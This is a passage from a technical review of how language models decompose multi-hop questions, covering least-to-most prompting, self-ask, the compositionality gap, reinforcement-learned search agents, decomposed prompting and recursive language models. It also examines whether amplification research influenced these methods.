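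Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. These models can split a problem without being shown how. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats the chain as a form of decomposition. It argues that errors are lowest when the chain is of intermediate length, and cites evidence that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can move models towards that length. A prompt that imposes its own list of sub-problems might therefore be unnecessary or even harmful.

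Direct tests of least-to-most prompts on reasoning models are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from MoNaCo, the test with questions that span dozens of Wikipedia pages. Wolfson and colleagues tried three prompts on models without reasoning training. Telling the models to think step by step did not improve on the original prompt, and neither did giving them examples with short explanations. Giving them examples with every intermediate question and answer helped every model.

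With this third prompt, the best of these models reached 55.0 F1, about the same as two reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini (54.9) and DeepSeek-R1 (53.8). This suggests that reasoning training and detailed examples can bring similar benefits. The experiment used these prompts only on the non-reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether a reasoning model would also gain from the examples.

Advice on prompting reasoning models conflicts. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) repeats a recommendation to give them plain prompts, because chain-of-thought prompting may make them perform worse. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) argues that examples in the prompt still improve their performance and reduce overthinking.

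*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared a plain instruction to think step by step with a longer prompt that also prohibited outside knowledge and common sense. On 100 GSM8K problems, the longer prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 93% to 97%. On 1,317 problems, it lowered the accuracy of a model that Khan calls GPT-5 from 96.36% to 94.00%, a difference of 31 problems.

This is weak evidence about decomposition. The longer prompt included an instruction to calculate step by step but none to list sub-problems, and Khan ran each test only once. The model's identifier is also dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model he tested. GSM8K has also become too easy to settle whether decomposition helps. With the plain instruction, the model failed on only 48 problems, so even a perfect decomposition prompt would have raised its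 score by less than four percentage points.

Length generalisation is still a problem, however. *The Imitation Game* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained to reason like a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that performs one small operation at a time. On problems longer than its training examples, it did better than DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to DeepSeek-R1's tendency to try many approaches and take shortcuts instead of following one procedure. The small model had the advantage of training on these kinds of task, but the result suggests that long reasoning doesn't automatically include a reliable way of splitting a problem.

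Some researchers now build decomposition into training or into the way a model reasons. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model learns to write sub-questions without solving them, and a second model receives these along with the original question. This division resembles the two stages of least-to-most prompting, but training replaces the hand-written examples.

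*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies models that reason in segments and summarise as they go. In its Sudoku experiments, the segments stayed about as long as those in training while total reasoning grew by orders of magnitude. According to the paper, this is much easier than ordinary length generalisation. Least-to-most prompting takes advantage of this too, since a twelve-word list needs more steps than the examples but no new kind of step.

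### Where least-to-most prompting came from

The name comes from educational psychology. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Libby and colleagues that compared ways of teaching play skills to children with autism. In least-to-most teaching, the teacher begins with the least help and gives more only if the learner needs it. In the prompting method, "least" and "most" refer instead to the difficulty of the sub-problems, and the model gets no extra help after a mistake.

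The paper's stated motive is to narrow the gap between machine learning and people, who can learn from a few examples, explain their reasoning and solve problems harder than any they have seen. Zhou's 2023 slides compare prompting with teaching children, and end with a conversation in which his daughter helps her younger brother divide 51 by 3. She asks him for 30 divided by 3, then 21 divided by 3, and then the sum of the two answers. In *LLM Reasoning*, Zhou (2024) presents decomposition as one of several reasoning strategies, alongside checking one's own work and recalling a related problem. He traces the use of written intermediate steps to a 2017 DeepMind paper on algebra problems.

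Neither the 2022 paper nor the text of either set of slides cites Christiano or Ought, or mentions amplification or factored cognition. The only alignment paper the slides cite is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which Zhou uses as an example of a chain of thought that need not go step by step.

The one indirect connection is the ONUS paper, which Zhou and colleagues cite as earlier work on decomposition. Its final version cites the amplification paper, so they could have learned of amplification this way. But they cite ONUS to point out how their method differs. ONUS needs trained models, and its sub-questions are independent of one another, whereas those in least-to-most prompting build on earlier answers. Zhou and colleagues do not repeat Perez's argument about questions that people cannot answer.

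Amplification and least-to-most prompting both use answers to easy problems to solve harder ones. For Zhou and colleagues, "harder" meant harder than the model's examples, and they chose tasks whose answers people could easily check, whereas Christiano and colleagues aimed at tasks beyond human scale. Least-to-most prompting also has no distillation step, so its answers to one problem do not help with the next. Within a problem, the model sees all its earlier sub-answers, whereas amplification isolates each sub-problem.

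The remaining similarity is recursion, a standard programming technique, and NLP researchers had their own reasons to study easy-to-hard generalisation. Lake and Baroni released SCAN in 2017, a year before the amplification paper. Two groups could therefore have reached the same general idea independently, and the claim that alignment research influenced the motive or technique of least-to-most prompting is unsupported.

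## Self-ask and the compositionality gap: a model that writes its own follow-up questions

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-ask, a prompting method in which a model writes one follow-up question, answers it, and then decides what to ask next. In least-to-most prompting, also from 2022, the model lists all its sub-questions before it answers any of them. The compositionality gap measures how often a model answers both parts of a question correctly but gets the combined question wrong.

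### Two ways to calculate the gap

In a hypothetical test of 100 two-hop questions, a model answers both single-hop parts correctly for 60 questions but gets the full question wrong for 24 of those 60. The compositionality gap is 40% as a share of the 60 questions with both parts right, or 24% as a share of all 100.

Dividing by all questions can make a weak model look better than it is. If a model got both parts right for only ten of 100 questions and then failed all ten combined questions, its gap would be 10%, although it never combined two facts correctly. Dividing by the number of questions with both parts right would give 100%.

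Papers do not always make clear which denominator they use for the compositionality gap. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) calls the gap a ratio, but its one-line definition leaves out the denominator. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, define the gap in words that suggest dividing by all examples, but for the percentages they report, they divide only by the examples where the model gets every part right. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, also count only questions for which the model gets each single fact right.

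A model may also answer a sub-question correctly by luck. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for each fact in several phrasings and count it as known only if every answer is correct. This removed between 15% and 44% of the cases that had passed the ordinary check. They use the number of remaining cases as the denominator.

### The self-ask format

A self-ask prompt contains worked examples with fixed labels. The version in *Small Models, Big Insights* (2024) tells the model to provide follow-up questions and intermediate answers, or to answer directly if it needs none. *KG-Infused RAG* (2025) reproduces four worked examples, including one that finds the founder of Craigslist and then his date of birth. For the earlier question about the singer of Radiohead, a trace in this format would look like this:

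| Label | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | When was the singer of Radiohead born? |
| Are follow up questions needed here | Yes. |
| Follow up | Who is the singer of Radiohead? |
| Intermediate answer | The singer of Radiohead is Thom Yorke. |
| Follow up | When was Thom Yorke born? |
| Intermediate answer | Thom Yorke was born on 7 October 1968. |
| So the final answer is | 7 October 1968 |

The model can write everything below the question as one continuous text. But the labels mark where each follow-up question ends, so a program can pause the model there and look up the answer. In *Graph Neural Network Enhanced Retrieval for Question Answering of LLMs* (2024), the program retrieves passages for each follow-up question and adds them to the prompt before the model writes the intermediate answer.

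*Stop-RAG* (2025) uses separate prompts for writing and answering follow-up questions. In the first, the model sees the original question and the trace so far, and must write only the next question, which has to target a fact that is still missing. In the second, it sees the new question and a Wikipedia snippet, and must answer from the snippet alone.

Self-ask works without extra training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with Self-RAG, in which the model must first be trained to write a special marker that requests a search.

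A list of sub-questions fixed in advance can also handle some bridge questions. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) gives the model two prepared sub-questions and inserts the first answer into the second question. The model then gives the final answer in response to a last prompt containing both questions and their answers. This works as long as the first answer only has to fill a gap. If a band has had two singers, a prepared question with one gap has no room for both. With self-ask, the model can ask when each was born, or which one the question means.

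Because of this flexibility, nobody knows in advance how many searches a question will take, and the model may stop too early. A wrong intermediate answer can also change which questions the model writes next.

### How large is the gap in newer models?

According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* recounts their finding that larger models did not have a smaller compositionality gap, and offers a possible reason. In LLaMA-2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, the first hop of the internal reasoning improved with size, but the paper found no such trend for the second.

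Khandelwal and Pavlick tested newer models on 18 tasks, each made of two functions. If f turns a book into its author and g turns an author into a year of birth, the combined task is g(f(x)). They compared the widest range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Opposite of a word, then its Spanish translation | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
| Add 100, then double | 922 → 1022 → 2044 |
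| Country of a park, then its capital | Mount Rainier National Park → United States → Washington, D.C. |
| Author of a book, then year of birth | *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* → John Boyne → 1971 |

The next table shows how often each model failed the combined task on examples where it got every part right. The two reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering.

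| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 18% |

Larger models tended to have a smaller gap here, unlike in the GPT-3 tests, although the gap did not shrink between Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion. Reasoning also narrowed the gap, but Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that OpenAI's models may have used external tools as well.

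The prompts probably made the gap look larger than it would be for ordinary questions. Each prompt showed ten input-output pairs, such as a book and a year, without stating the rule that linked each input to its output. A model could therefore fail because it did not work out the rule, even if it could have combined the facts. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap remained but shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it.

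Detkov and colleagues asked DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models ordinary questions, such as what year the director of *Jaws* was born, with reasoning turned off. The models answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory, although they could answer every single-hop part. On questions with four or more hops, they got at most 12% right.

Small models fail at a similar rate. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between one and two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. They correctly answered 19 or 20 of the single-hop questions for each hop, but only 11 to 14 of the combined questions. They typically gave the answer to the first hop, so a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country might answer "Denmark".

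Training makes a difference even among models that know about the same number of facts. Yu and colleagues asked models which of two events came first, after checking that each model reliably knew both dates. Qwen3-8B, which its developers had trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, failed none of 17 questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed three of 25. DeepHermes-3, which had learned to imitate written reasoning, failed nine of 19, about as many as it would have failed by guessing. The samples are small, and the models also differ in other ways. On questions that needed six facts, all the models failed at least two thirds of the time.

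The strongest models do better on at least one related task. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that they can reliably follow five or six hops in a lookup test without writing out any reasoning. Looking up facts may be easier than recalling them, so this does not contradict the results on recall.

### Why writing down the intermediate answer helps

Detkov and colleagues also put the facts into the prompt, replacing real names with invented ones and mixing in 16 irrelevant chains. The same three models then answered every two-hop question correctly. This suggests one reason self-ask works. Once a model has written "Thom Yorke", the name is in its context and it only has to recall one more fact. Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since 70% to 75% of the failures disappeared when they let models write a chain of thought.

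Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on the network's internal workings. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, presenting every fact by itself but only some in two-hop combinations. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact was among those used in the combinations.

By the fifth layer, the network had identified the entity that links the two facts. The later layers then had to look up a fact about that entity, but single facts had only trained them to output an answer that earlier layers had already found. Zhang and colleagues got the network to generalise by passing its output through the same layers a second time. Self-ask may do something similar in text, since the model reads its own intermediate answer as new input and processes it from the first layer.

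Even with the facts in the prompt, however, a model can fail to combine them. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct facts about fictional families, places and numbers. It answered all the sub-questions correctly in 36 of 165 cases, but got the combined question wrong in 32 of those 36. They conclude that the main difficulty is combining facts, not recalling them.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure in models trained from scratch. The prompt gave three people's birth years and specified which of them was born in the same year as each of three others. When asked for the birth year of one of these others, the best models, which had eight billion parameters, were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage over guessing.

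These models are probably weaker than the ones for which prompts solved the problem, and the tasks differ too. Even Detkov and colleagues' models struggled when the prompt described a random network of points. They could name a direct neighbour of a point almost every time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. So recall seems to be the main obstacle for strong models and simple facts, but not for every model or task.

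A model doesn't always need the intermediate answer, either. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the internal states of a small Llama model into words. When the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no sign of the director, even when the answer was right. Tasks with visible intermediate answers were only slightly more likely to have high accuracy.

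### From prompts to trained search agents

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used reinforcement learning to train language models to write their own search queries. *ParallelSearch* (2025) describes an influential early system, Search-R1. While reasoning, the model encloses a query in special markers, which trigger a search. The program adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there.

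*Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025) builds on Search-R1 in a system called ExpandSearch, which works as follows:

1. The prompt gives the question and tells the model to search whenever it lacks some knowledge, as often as it likes.
2. The model writes one query or several. The search engine can run several at once, which suits comparisons such as the one between Washington and Lincoln.
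3. A retrieval model finds passages in a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, and the program inserts them into the text.
4. The model reads the passages and either searches again or gives its final answer.

This resembles self-ask with a search engine, but the model learns what to ask from training rather than from worked examples. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which explains the markers but contains no example of splitting a question.

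The training signal usually comes from the final answer. According to *SubSearch* (2026), Search-R1's reward is exact match, and its training questions come from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a dataset of mostly simpler questions. One of the two training algorithms used for Search-R1, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all rewards) / (standard deviation of all rewards)

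Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of five attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. The model becomes more likely to write the queries from the correct attempts, although nobody has judged the queries themselves.

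If every attempt at a question fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. This is a problem early in training, when agents struggle to write good sub-queries (*Search-GRT*, 2026). *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) describes several remedies, such as first training the agent on successful attempts by a stronger model. *SubSearch* instead adds rewards for intermediate steps.

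Training doesn't improve results on every test. Bamboogle is a set of two-hop questions from the self-ask paper. *ReSearch* (2025) describes them as hand-written and too difficult for a popular search engine to answer. *SubSearch* gives these exact-match scores for two versions of Search-R1 and for Search-o1, which uses prompting without reinforcement learning:

| System | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
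| Search-o1 | 22.1 | 32.0 |
| Search-R1, starting from a base model | 29.7 | 12.8 |
| Search-R1, starting from an instruction-tuned model | 33.1 | 23.2 |

Search-R1 did better on HotpotQA, which supplied some of its training questions, but worse on Bamboogle. *ReSearch* tests generalisation more directly by training only on MuSiQue and also evaluating on HotpotQA, Bamboogle and another dataset.

Newer agents can search for much longer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, includes an agent that can make up to 100 tool calls per question in training and 200 in evaluation. Another language model judges its answers. The agent's instructions still include splitting questions into independent sub-problems, so its developers did not leave decomposition entirely to training.

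Of these papers, only *IterCOMP* (2026) traces later methods directly to self-ask, describing those that combine reasoning, retrieval and self-reflection as extensions of it. ExpandSearch takes its training framework from Search-R1 and cites Press and colleagues for Bamboogle. *Search-GRT* lists four earlier approaches to answering questions with retrieval (IRCoT, ReAct, CoRAG and DeepRAG), followed by Search-R1, but does not list self-ask. *Can David Beat Goliath?* cites Press and colleagues when it defines the task, but not as a source for its method.

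### Where self-ask came from

*Exploring Prompt Engineering* (2024), a review of prompting methods, says that self-ask derives from chain-of-thought prompting. Song, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Communication Theory Perspective on Prompting Engineering Methods for Large Language Models*, group self-ask with least-to-most prompting and earlier systems that split questions. Neither description mentions amplification, but both are weak evidence about history because they classify methods by how they work. Song and colleagues also confuse two of the earlier systems, crediting Min with the unsupervised method and Perez with the one that marks spans in the question.

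Sewon Min, who co-wrote the self-ask paper, connects it to both fields. She had also co-written the DecompRC paper, and Perez and colleagues thanked both her and Christiano for feedback on ONUS. She could have learned of amplification through ONUS, but she already knew how to split questions from her own work.

The order of steps in self-ask is closer to amplification than the order in ONUS or least-to-most prompting is. In the 2018 amplification scheme, the human also reads each sub-answer before writing the next sub-question, so the stored transcripts have the same order as a self-ask trace. But bridge questions require this order anyway, so the resemblance is weak evidence that amplification influenced self-ask.

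Self-ask lacks the more specific features. The model does not split its follow-up questions further, and in the basic version it has the whole trace in its context when it answers each one. There is also no distillation step. The later search agents are trained on their own attempts, but they still have to search when they answer, and their training relies on questions with known answers.

It is not known whether amplification influenced self-ask. Nothing its authors have said about their motive settles the question, and the later descriptions and the resemblance can't settle it either.

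## Decomposed prompting: sub-questions as calls to a library of functions

In self-ask, one model writes the follow-up questions and, in the basic version, also answers them. Decomposed prompting sends each sub-question to a separate prompt or program that handles only one kind of task. Its developers had first tried the idea with trained networks in *Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020).

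### Text Modular Networks: questions that the available models can answer

Earlier systems decided how to split a question without considering which model would answer the parts. A high-level QDMR, for example, can contain the step "Which is earlier?", which an ordinary reading model cannot answer. Khot and colleagues instead designed their system, ModularQA, around the models they had, a reading model trained on SQuAD 2 and a calculator. The calculator can find the difference between two numbers or dates, subtract a percentage from 100, and compare two values to choose between two answers.

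A third component, the next-question generator, chooses one of the two models and writes a question for it. If D is the generator, q the hard question, p the passage and Aₜ the model with the name t, then step i is

(tᵢ, qᵢ) = D(q, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁)

aᵢ = Aₜᵢ(qᵢ, p)

The generator receives all earlier sub-questions and sub-answers, while the reading model receives only the new sub-question and the passage. The process stops when the generator outputs an end marker, and the last sub-answer becomes the final answer. One example from DROP has a passage in which the services sector shrank in 2002 and rebounded in 2003. The question is how many years the rebound took.

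| Step | Model | Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading model | In what year did the services sector rebound? | 2003 |
| 2 | Reading model | When did the services sector start to take a dip? | 2002 |
| 3 | Calculator | `diff(2003, 2002)` | 1 |

The phrase "start to take a dip" does not occur in the original question. DecompRC copies its sub-questions from the original, so it could not have produced that phrase.

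Khot and colleagues could have used human-written decompositions, such as those in Break, to help train the generator. They wanted a method that did not need such costly annotation, so they produced the training examples automatically:

1. They trained BART, a network that generates text, to write a SQuAD question from a paragraph, an answer and a few words to use. It learned to write the kind of question that the reading model can answer.
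2. For each hard question, hand-written rules guessed the intermediate answers. If the question asks for a difference and the reference answer is 1, the program looks in the passage for two numbers or dates that differ by 1.
3. BART wrote questions for the guessed answers, and the program kept those that the reading model answered as expected.
4. The generator learned from the resulting sequences.

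This procedure found a decomposition that led to the reference answer for about half the questions. The trained generator did better than its training data, and 81% of its decompositions led to the reference answer.

When it answers a new question, ModularQA searches over many possible decompositions. It samples several first questions, gets an answer to each, samples several continuations of each, and so on. It gives every chain u a score, where lower is better:

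score(u) = θ(u) + 10 δ(u)

θ is the number of new words in the sub-questions divided by the number of words in the original question. δ is the probability, according to a trained classifier, that the chain leads to a wrong answer, and it counts as zero until the chain is complete. With invented numbers, a chain with θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.3 scores 3.1. Another with θ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05 scores 0.7 and wins, although it introduces more new words. A chain's score never falls as the chain grows, so the program can drop any partial chain that already scores worse than the best complete one.

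The table gives F1 on 5,924 HotpotQA questions and on 2,371 DROP questions of the kinds the calculator supports. The specialist systems, Quark for HotpotQA and NumNet+V2 for DROP, do not split questions.

| System | DROP | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| ModularQA | 87.9 | 61.8 |
| ModularQA without search | 60.2 | 42.4 |
| DecompRC | | 70.3 |
| Specialist system | 91.6 | 75.5 |

Search mattered because the reading model often could not answer the generator's first choice of question but could answer a different one. On HotpotQA, 65% of ModularQA's errors came from intermediate questions with several answers or a yes-or-no answer, which neither of its models could give. ModularQA was more robust than its DROP score suggests, reaching 63.3 F1 on 239 slightly altered DROP questions, compared with 56.2 for NumNet+V2. Crowd workers preferred ModularQA's sub-questions to DecompRC's as explanations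 of an answer for 68% of 155 questions.

### Replacing the trained parts with prompts

Khot and three of his co-authors later rebuilt this design around large language models. In *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the system has three parts:

- The decomposer is a language model with a few-shot prompt whose examples show hard problems already split.
- Each sub-task handler does one kind of sub-task. It can be a language model with its own few-shot prompt, another decomposer, a trained model or an ordinary program.
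- The controller is a program that passes text between the decomposer and the handlers.

Together they produce what the researchers call a prompting program, a sequence of triples

P = ((f₁, Q₁, A₁), …, (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ))

in which fᵢ is the name of a handler, Qᵢ the sub-question and Aᵢ the handler's answer. The decomposer writes f₁ and Q₁. The controller sends Q₁ to that handler, adds the answer to the decomposer's prompt and asks for the next pair. When the decomposer writes an end marker, the controller returns Aₖ. As in QDMR, a sub-question can refer to an earlier answer as #1.

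This removes the need to make training data for a next-question generator. Decomposed prompting also follows the decomposer's most likely output at each step instead of searching over alternatives. ModularQA's scores fell by 19 points on HotpotQA and 28 on DROP when it ran without search, but it was limited to questions its reading model could answer, whereas a prompt writer can adapt each handler to the questions it will receive.

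### A letter problem, step by step

In the first test, the model has to take the letter at a given position in each word of a name and join the letters with spaces. The researchers found that text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, was poor at finding a letter by position even with examples. They therefore split that sub-task again. For the third letters of "Grace Hopper", the controller should go through these steps:

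| Step | Handler | Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `split` | What are the words in "Grace Hopper"? | Grace, Hopper |
| 2 | `str_position` | What is the letter at position 3 in "Grace"? | a |
| 2.1 | `split` | What are the letters and their positions in "Grace"? | (G, 1), (r, 2), (a, 3), (c, 4), (e, 5) |
| 2.2 | `arr_position` | What is at position 3 in this list? | a |
| 3 | `str_position` | What is the letter at position 3 in "Hopper"? | p |
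| 4 | `merge` | Concatenate "a" and "p" using a space. | a p |

The decomposer writes steps 2 and 3 as one question with an instruction to repeat it for each word. Steps 2 and 3 each contain two smaller steps. The `split` handler appears at both levels because its examples cover words as well as letters. The `arr_position` handler receives only a numbered list and a position, not the name or the original task. This short problem takes about 16 calls to the model, including the decomposer's own turns.

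Khot and colleagues tested 100 names in each condition. The examples in their prompts used three-word names and the first, fourth and last letters, while the tests asked for the third letter in names of up to five words. Decomposed prompting stayed close to 100% accuracy as the names got longer, while chain-of-thought accuracy fell noticeably. Decomposed prompting also did better than least-to-most prompting.

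To find out whether the procedure or the separate prompts made the difference, the researchers wrote out the whole procedure as one chain of thought, including the numbered letters. This version also did worse than decomposed prompting, so the model gained something from seeing each sub-task in its own prompt. The separate prompts also contained more examples of each sub-task, which may account for part of the gain. All the remaining errors the researchers found came from handlers. In one case, the `arr_position` handler returned "c" as the third letter of "Nancy".

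### Reversing a list by recursion

A decomposer can also call itself. To reverse a list of words, it splits the list in half, sends each half to the `reverse` handler, which is the same prompt, and joins the results with the second half first. Lists of fewer than four words are the base case, which the model reverses directly with a chain of thought. With letters standing for words, the list A to H goes through three levels:

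| Level | Lists to reverse | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDEFGH | HGFEDCBA |
| 2 | ABCD, EFGH | DCBA, HGFE |
| 3 (base case) | AB, CD, EF, GH | BA, DC, FE, HG |

The splits happen from the top down and the joins from the bottom up. Least-to-most prompting also builds on solutions to smaller problems, but it has to list all the problems before solving any.

The lists in the examples had three to five items, and the test lists had up to ten. Khot and colleagues used the older text-davinci-001. With ordinary chain of thought, it could not reverse any list longer than those in the examples, and the recursive prompt made it much more accurate. The same recursion written out as a single chain of thought failed because the text became too long and convoluted. The newer text-davinci-002 could reverse the lists without recursion, so in this experiment decomposition made up for a weakness that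 the newer model did not have.

Khot and colleagues say the number of model calls grows with the logarithm of the list's length n, or O(log n), but this is true only of the number of levels. Both halves of each list need reversing, so the eight-item list takes seven reversals over three levels. In an alternative version, the decomposer removes one word at a time and reverses the rest, which takes six nested reversals for the same list. This version was more accurate on longer lists.

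### Giving a handler its own examples, or a search engine

GPT-3's context window held only 2,049 tokens, so long passages were a problem for few-shot prompts. The researchers tested this with CommaQA-E, a dataset of questions about invented films, people and awards. One question is what awards went to films produced by people born in 1910. The decomposer generates sub-questions about who was born that year, then which films each person produced, then which awards each film won.

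A chain-of-thought example needs the whole passage next to the reasoning, so the researchers had to shrink the dataset to fit four such examples into the prompt. The decomposer's examples need no passage, because splitting the question does not depend on it. That left room for eight question-and-answer examples in each handler's prompt. Decomposed prompting was more accurate than chain of thought in every comparison. Three specialised handlers did slightly better than one general handler but required more prompts. Part of decomposed prompting's advantage over chain of thought arose because prompts had to be short at the time. GPT-5 accepts 272,000 tokens, enough for many passages.

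A handler can also be a search engine, which supplies facts that the model may lack. To find the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured, the decomposer first generates a sub-question about which company made it. The handler searches a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs and uses the results to return "Mack Rides". The next sub-question is which country that company is from. A final handler then answers the original question using all the retrieved paragraphs.

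Khot and colleagues tested this on 300 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, using code-davinci-002 and smaller Flan-T5 models. Decomposition had a higher F1 than a single search with the whole question in every case except code-davinci-002 on HotpotQA, where the two scored about the same. The single search returned up to ten paragraphs and the search for each sub-question up to six, so the decomposed system may also have read more text. Since the last handler answers the original question, the sub-questions serve mainly to find evidence, as they did in the Combined system that Wolfson and colleagues built for Break.

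### Fourteen points from reading the answer correctly

The paper's most striking results are in arithmetic. On 300 GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 36% with chain of thought to 50.6%. On 200 problems from MultiArith, an easier dataset, it rose from 78% to 95%. But the model did not split these problems into sub-questions, and its reasoning did not improve.

The baseline program looked for the number after "answer is" in the chain of thought. In one problem, Parker chews four pieces of gum a day and needs enough 15-piece packs for 30 days. The model correctly worked out that he needs eight packs, but its last sentence did not contain "answer is", so the program found no answer. Khot and colleagues added a handler that reads the finished chain of thought and extracts the result.

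They present this as an advantage of modular design, because a developer can find and replace the faulty part. The 14 to 17 points measure how often the old extraction method missed an answer, so they are not evidence that splitting a problem helps a model solve it.

### A path from amplification through a list of citations

Khot and colleagues write that they took "particular inspiration" from Text Modular Networks. They compare the decomposer to a program and the handlers to a software library whose parts a developer can test, share and replace. For recursion, they name merge sort, which sorts a list by splitting it in half, sorting each half and merging the results.

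Neither paper's reference list contains the amplification paper or anything by Ought. Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the amplification paper, appear in the lists for work on other subjects. The 2022 list cites a paper by Christiano and 19 others on the GPT-3 version that Khot and colleagues used, and the 2020 list cites a paper Amodei co-wrote on querying databases. The acknowledgments in the 2022 paper list a US National Science Foundation grant and no funder of AI safety research.

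Both papers are indirectly linked to the amplification paper, because they cite the final version of the ONUS paper, which cites it. The 2022 paper mentions ONUS only as one of eight works in a list of modular systems. Such a citation shows that the researchers knew of ONUS and considered it related, but not that they read its introduction closely, followed the reference to amplification or used what they found there. Almost anyone writing about decomposition after 2020 would cite ONUS, so the citation is weak evidence of influence.

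The *Text Modular Networks* paper is better evidence that Khot had read about ONUS, because it criticises the method. It argues that the sub-questions ONUS generates do not capture the reasoning a question requires and serve mainly to retrieve evidence. The criticism is about technique, and the paper does not mention Perez's long-term motive. Its own stated motives are to reuse existing models and to make a system's reasoning easy to follow.

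### Does programming explain the resemblance?

Of the five main methods, decomposed prompting looks the most like amplification. Its handlers can split their own sub-questions, to any depth, and each is given only its own task. Both features would be better evidence of influence from factored cognition than splitting alone, unless ideas from programming are enough to explain them.

The analogy to a library of functions fully explains the recursion, since the list-reversal prompt has a base case, a recursive step and a join, like merge sort. The researchers also decided in advance which handlers would split their questions further, and most handlers are specialists that never call themselves. In HCH, every worker is the same kind of agent and decides for itself whether to split its question.

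The isolation of the handlers also has a source in ordinary programming, where a function receives only its arguments so that programmers can test it separately and reuse it elsewhere. Khot and colleagues give these reasons, and isolation also saved space in a short context window. Ought wanted isolated workers so that thinking would consist of small tasks that a machine can learn to imitate. The two aims lead to different designs when isolation makes the task harder. In the search experiment, Khot and colleagues gave the last handler the original question and all the evidence, which someone studying factored cognition would have had a reason to avoid.

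Decomposed prompting has no distillation step either, and the researchers chose tasks with known answers. Everything in the method could have come from programming and earlier work on modular systems. Someone on the team may still have had amplification in mind, but the claim that it influenced the motive or the technique is unsupported.

### Language models that call themselves

Since late 2025, researchers have built systems in which a language model decides when to call another copy of itself. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes one for inputs too long for a model to read. A program stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length. The model then writes code to inspect the input, cut it into pieces and call a language model on each piece. Because the calls are part of the code, a short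 loop can make thousands of them. The program stops when the code sets a variable for the final answer.

The researchers varied the depth of recursion. At depth 0, the model can write code but cannot call another model. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model. At depths 2 and 3, the models it calls have their own Python sessions and can make further calls. The table gives scores on OOLONG, where the answer depends on nearly every line of the input, and on OOLONG-Pairs, where it depends on nearly every pair of entries.

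| Set-up | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

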